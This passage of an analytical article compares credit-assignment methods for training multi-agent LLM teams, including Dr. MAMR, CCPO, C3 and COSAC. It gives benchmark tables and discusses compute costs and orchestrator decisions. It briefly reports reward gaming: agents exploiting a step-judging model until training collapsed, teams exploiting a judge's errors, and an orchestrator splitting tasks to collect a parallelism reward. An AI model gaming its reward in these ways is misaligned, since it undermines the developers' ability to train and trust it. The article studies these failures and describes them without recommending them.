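where $Z_t$ is the push without the division. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both end in the right answer, and $Z_t$ is the same in both, training encourages each message in the short run twice as strongly. Their argument is that this teaches the agents to finish early, and that blank or copied messages are an easy way to do so. Over the first 20 training steps, runs with such messages did have fewer turns.

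However, the argument only works for right answers. The paper claims that a short wrong run is also penalised less than a long one, but the formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, a message gets a push of −1/2 in the two-turn run and −1/4 in the four-turn run. If lazy and active runs are right equally often, the positive and negative pushes cancel for both, and dividing by $T$ favours neither on average.

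Redundancy is another likely cause. Since both roles use the same network, the meta-thinking agent can often solve the problem alone. Once it does, the reasoning agent's message makes no difference to the score, so the shared reward doesn't favor useful messages over useless ones.

### Rewarding influence

Whatever the cause, removing the division by $T$ seems to help. It is one of three changes in Dr. MAMR, the method Zhang and colleagues propose. When they put the division back, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.3% to 47.9%.

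The second change is a bonus for messages that influence the next one. The training program deletes a message from the history and computes how much the probability of the next message changes. It averages this change over messages with nearly the same meaning, including ones from other runs, so that wording matters less. The paper calls this calculation Shapley-inspired, but unlike the Shapley value, it doesn't average over groups of agents. As printed, the formula is negative for a message that makes the next one more likely, so its sign would have to be reversed for the bonus to reward influence.

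Influence can be bad, as with the wrong calculation in the ELLIPSE example, which strongly influenced the final answer. The bonus has a weight of only 0.1, so training still relies on the final answer's score to separate good influence from bad. Training without the bonus lowered the OlympiadBench result to 45.3%.

Finally, the reasoning agent learns to discard its earlier work and start again. It earns a reward if hiding that work raises the network's confidence in a correct final answer or lowers its confidence in a wrong one. Without this change, accuracy was 50.6%.

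The table gives average accuracy over seven maths tests, in per cent, for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters:

| Model size | One agent with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The two-agent team trained with ReMA did worse than a single agent at every model size. ReMA's training was also unstable, and its reward dropped to zero after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model. Dr. MAMR did better than both ReMA and the single agent, but credit assignment may not explain the whole gain, because its agents also learned from examples of restarting that GPT-4o helped to write. Both agents' influence rose during training with Dr. MAMR, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork because the method rewards influence directly.

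Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a per-turn score from a model that judges reasoning steps. Training collapsed within 30 steps, and they concluded that the agents had learned to exploit the judge. The printed formula suggests a simpler explanation, because it adds the judge's score to the probability ratio in the PPO update instead of to the advantage. If the score is large enough, clipping stops the update from making actions in good runs more likely, while still letting it make actions in bad runs less likely.

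### Comparing agents with others in the same role

Some methods keep the shared score but change the baseline. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on the Dr. MAS method attributes unstable training to agents sharing a baseline even though their rewards are distributed differently. SPIRAL gave each player in a game its own baseline for a similar reason.

Hierarchies make it harder to compare agents fairly, because an orchestrator may act once while its sub-agents act many times. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) introduces M-GRPO, a version of GRPO for teams made up of an orchestrator and its sub-agents. Comparing each agent only with others at the same level makes the baselines fairer. But if both levels learn from the final score alone, a sub-agent is still penalized for a good report when the run fails.

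### Removing the planner

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, compare the team with what it could do without one member. Their method, CCPO, trains a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. For each team run, the Solver also answers the question once on its own. The Thinker's credit is the difference:

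$$\Delta = R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}$$

The Thinker's reward is a difference reward with silence as the default action. The Thinker gets 1 if only the team was right, −1 if only the lone Solver was right, and 0 otherwise. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's score and the score it gets working alone. The team's score has more weight in the mixture if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

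Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the Thinker's average gradient unchanged and can make it less noisy. But their proof compares it with a reward that has no baseline, and GRPO already subtracts the group's average score, which accounts for how hard the question is. The remaining variation in the lone Solver's score is mostly chance, because the Solver writes a new answer each time without seeing the Thinker's text. If the team and the lone Solver are each right half the time on a question, subtracting the lone Solver's score doubles the variance of the Thinker's signal without changing, on average, which of its messages score higher. Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards reduced noise because both terms contained the same teammates' actions, but the two terms in CCPO come from separate runs.

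CCPO beat shared reward on MATH500 for all four models trained with GRPO, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all the reported tests with GRPO, it won 13 comparisons and lost 5. In one of those losses, on a 40-problem test, AMC23, it scored 45.0% against 57.5% for shared reward. With another optimiser, GSPO, CCPO won 7, lost 5 and tied 3. Every result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences. The gains may come from the Solver's new reward instead of the Thinker's credit, since the experiments don't test the two separately.

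The trained teams used the Thinker, since removing it at test time lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models tested.

The same paper also tests SEPO, a method that uses less compute, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings shift each agent's reward slightly, but a right answer always earns a positive reward and a wrong one a negative reward. SEPO's results were also mixed.

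### Replaying from a recorded state

Unlike a StarCraft battle, a team's text-only conversation can often be restarted from an earlier point. If the record contains everything that later agents read, a program can restore it up to some message, replace that message, and let the rest of the team continue. Chen and colleagues based their method, C3, on this idea.

Their training setup has a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that writes the solution. For each question, the Reasoner writes two plans and the Actor writes four solutions to each. Suppose the first plan leads to three right answers and the second to one. The plans' average scores are 0.75 and 0.25, so their credits are 0.5 and −0.5. C3 compares each solution only with the other three written for the same plan:

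| | First plan (three of four right) | Second plan (one of four right) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for a right solution | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Credit for a wrong solution | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |

An Actor that reaches the right answer from a poor plan therefore receives more credit than one that reaches it from a good plan. A good plan also keeps its credit when one Actor makes a mistake. Under a shared score, all four correct solutions would have received the same credit.

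The credit C3 assigns is correct on average if the record is complete. If a sub-agent has changed a website or uses a memory that the record leaves out, restoring the recorded text doesn't recreate the original situation, so the credit may be wrong on average.

C3 can also be used to check other credit methods. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages by the value they estimated from 16 continuations of each, then compared other estimates with that ranking. C3 with four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with it, close to the 0.73 between two independent sets of 16. A critic trained on the same runs had a correlation of only 0.29, which stayed below C3's even with four times as much training data. In Moghaddasi's wildfire experiment, learned estimates of credit also disagreed with replays.

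An estimate that is correct on average can still be imprecise. Chen and colleagues split each message's four continuations into two pairs and checked whether both pairs ranked the alternatives the same way. For the first message in a run, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The ten-agent correlation is so low mainly because the first agent has little effect on the final answer, so its alternatives barely differ in value. By the paper's formula, raising the correlation from 0.01 to 0.5 would take more than 100 continuations of each alternative instead of four. Later messages in the chain may be easier to judge.

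For training, Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same group-relative score, and MAPPO, which uses a central critic. All three started from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Average accuracy over five training runs, in per cent, was:

| Test | MAPPO | MAGRPO (shared score) | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
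| CMATH | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

The gain on MATH500 is large and consistent across runs, but some of it may come from the agents learning to finish within their limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). In a second experiment, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and only one trained model per method, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of 2.3 points over four tests, and MAPPO by 1.2. MAGRPO's training became unstable.

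### Fitting a sum to the team's score

Replaying requires the checker to score every continuation. This takes few resources for a maths answer but can take many if the score comes from a large model or a physical test. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra scoring by fitting a simple model to the existing scores. Like VDN, this model represents the team's score as a sum with one term per agent. COSAC finds the terms with a single regression on each batch of runs.

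Because the agents act in order, an agent also gets credit for how it changes its successors' choices. Suppose the first of the two workers works half the time, and the second sees what the first did. The second works 90% of the time if the first works and 10% if it rests. In a large sample, the best-fitting sum gives working a value of 7 points for the first worker and 3 for the second. When the first worker works, COSAC's credit has two parts:

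$$\underbrace{7 \times (1 - 0.5)}_{\text{own part}} + \underbrace{3 \times (0.9 - 0.5)}_{\text{effect on the second worker}} = 3.5 + 1.2 = 4.7$$

This is exactly right, because the team earns 9.6 on average when the first worker works and 4.9 overall. The second worker's credit is less accurate because, as with VDN, the sum leaves out the 2 points the team earns only when both work. If the second worker works after the first has rested, the team earns 2 instead of an average of 0.2, so the true credit is 1.8, but the sum gives $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$.

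COSAC estimates the effect on later agents by having them write new continuations, which it scores with the fitted sum instead of the real checker. It also sorts messages into a limited number of categories, because a regression can't give every possible text its own term. For multiple-choice questions, the category is the answer the agent chose. For code, COSAC groups texts with similar meanings.

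Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on small games with known rewards. They measured regret, the reward lost during training compared with the best possible. Shared reward did slightly better with two agents (0.116 against COSAC's 0.125), but COSAC did better with ten (0.102 against 0.125). In a two-agent game where the reward depends entirely on the combination of actions, COSAC's plain sum did worse than shared reward (0.144 against 0.104). Adding a term for each pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of these terms grows quickly with team size.

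They then trained four small language models to answer science questions one after another. When the reward required the models to agree on the right answer, COSAC lowered regret by 17% compared with shared reward. When the reward depended on each model's own correctness, COSAC still learned slightly faster, but shared reward finished slightly higher.

In a coding test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on 10 short programs. COSAC lowered regret by 61%, but one of the tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, COSAC lowered regret by 24%. The overall difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.051$), and both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 pairs of runs. These experiments measured how quickly the teams learned the tasks they trained on, so they don't show how well the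 teams would handle new ones.

Chen and colleagues also mention two other approaches from 2026. SHARP uses Shapley values, and MAPPA uses another AI model to score each action.

### What counts as equal compute

None of these comparisons matched every cost of training:

| Method | Matched with shared reward | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR (Zhang and colleagues) | Base model | Extra passes through the network, examples of restarting |
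| CCPO (Li and colleagues) | Training questions, checker, optimiser | Extra answers from the Solver alone, and their scores |
| C3 (Chen and colleagues) | Eight scored answers per question | C3 writes 10 messages, shared reward 16 |
| COSAC (Deshmukh and colleagues) | Number of runs and scores | Four unscored continuations per agent for every run |

C3 has the strongest comparison with shared reward, because it used no more scores and generated fewer messages. COSAC requires much more generation than the method it was compared with. In the coding test, 12 runs by four agents require 192 extra continuations, though most cover only part of a run. Unit tests take little compute, so a developer might do better by using the extra compute for additional complete runs with a shared reward. COSAC makes more sense when scoring takes the most resources.

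The choice of budget can also reverse a result. In experiments by Deshmukh and colleagues, C3 did worse than shared reward. On the science questions with the agreement reward, its average reward during training was 0.56, compared with 0.66 for shared reward. They explain that in the small games, C3 used reward evaluations on replays, which left fewer for updates. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, replays replaced ordinary runs, so C3 made as many updates as the other methods. Both results can be correct, but each group found that its own method did best, and neither had a strong reason to tune the other's.

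The trained teams were also small, with two agents for Dr. MAMR, CCPO and C3 and four for COSAC. All the language tasks had answers that a program could check. When another model has to judge the result, its errors add noise to every method, and a team may learn to exploit those errors.

### Whether to start another agent

An orchestrator has to decide whether a task needs a sub-agent, and a record of past runs may not show whether starting one was a good decision. Suppose an orchestrator starts a sub-agent for every hard question and for none of the easy ones, and the team gets 40% of the hard questions and 80% of the easy ones right. Sub-agents look harmful in this record, but the orchestrator might have solved only 20% of the hard questions alone, in which case using a sub-agent doubled its success rate. The record can't show whether sub-agents helped because it contains no hard question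 attempted without one.

In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls this the non-identifiability of the decision to start a sub-agent. Measuring the effect of that decision requires runs in which the orchestrator made the other choice. GRPO can provide some because it runs the same question several times, but only while the orchestrator still starts a sub-agent in some runs and not in others. A replay method can force the other choice from a saved record, but this requires another run.

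If sub-agents learn at the same time as the orchestrator, the value of starting a sub-agent keeps changing. A developer can avoid this by training only the orchestrator. The fixed sub-agents are then part of the environment, so only the orchestrator needs credit, but the sub-agents can't learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator.

Developers can also reward the orchestration itself. Zhang lists rewards for the time saved by working in parallel, for splitting the task correctly and for combining the results well. These rewards give earlier feedback than a reward for the final answer, but they can conflict with it. An orchestrator rewarded for working in parallel could earn more by splitting a task that one agent would do better alone.

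The survey's clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot trained the model's "Agent Swarm" with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning and reports that it can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. For the next version, K2.6, the company reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats these figures as a description of the product's scale, not as independent evidence about its training. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public documentation of whether either company trains the coordination itself with reinforcement learning.

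At that scale, replaying every decision would take a lot of computation. The orchestrator's decision to stop poses a similar problem, because the record ends there and doesn't show what more work would have achieved. Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains this decision among the 84 works and systems in the survey, which runs to May 2026.
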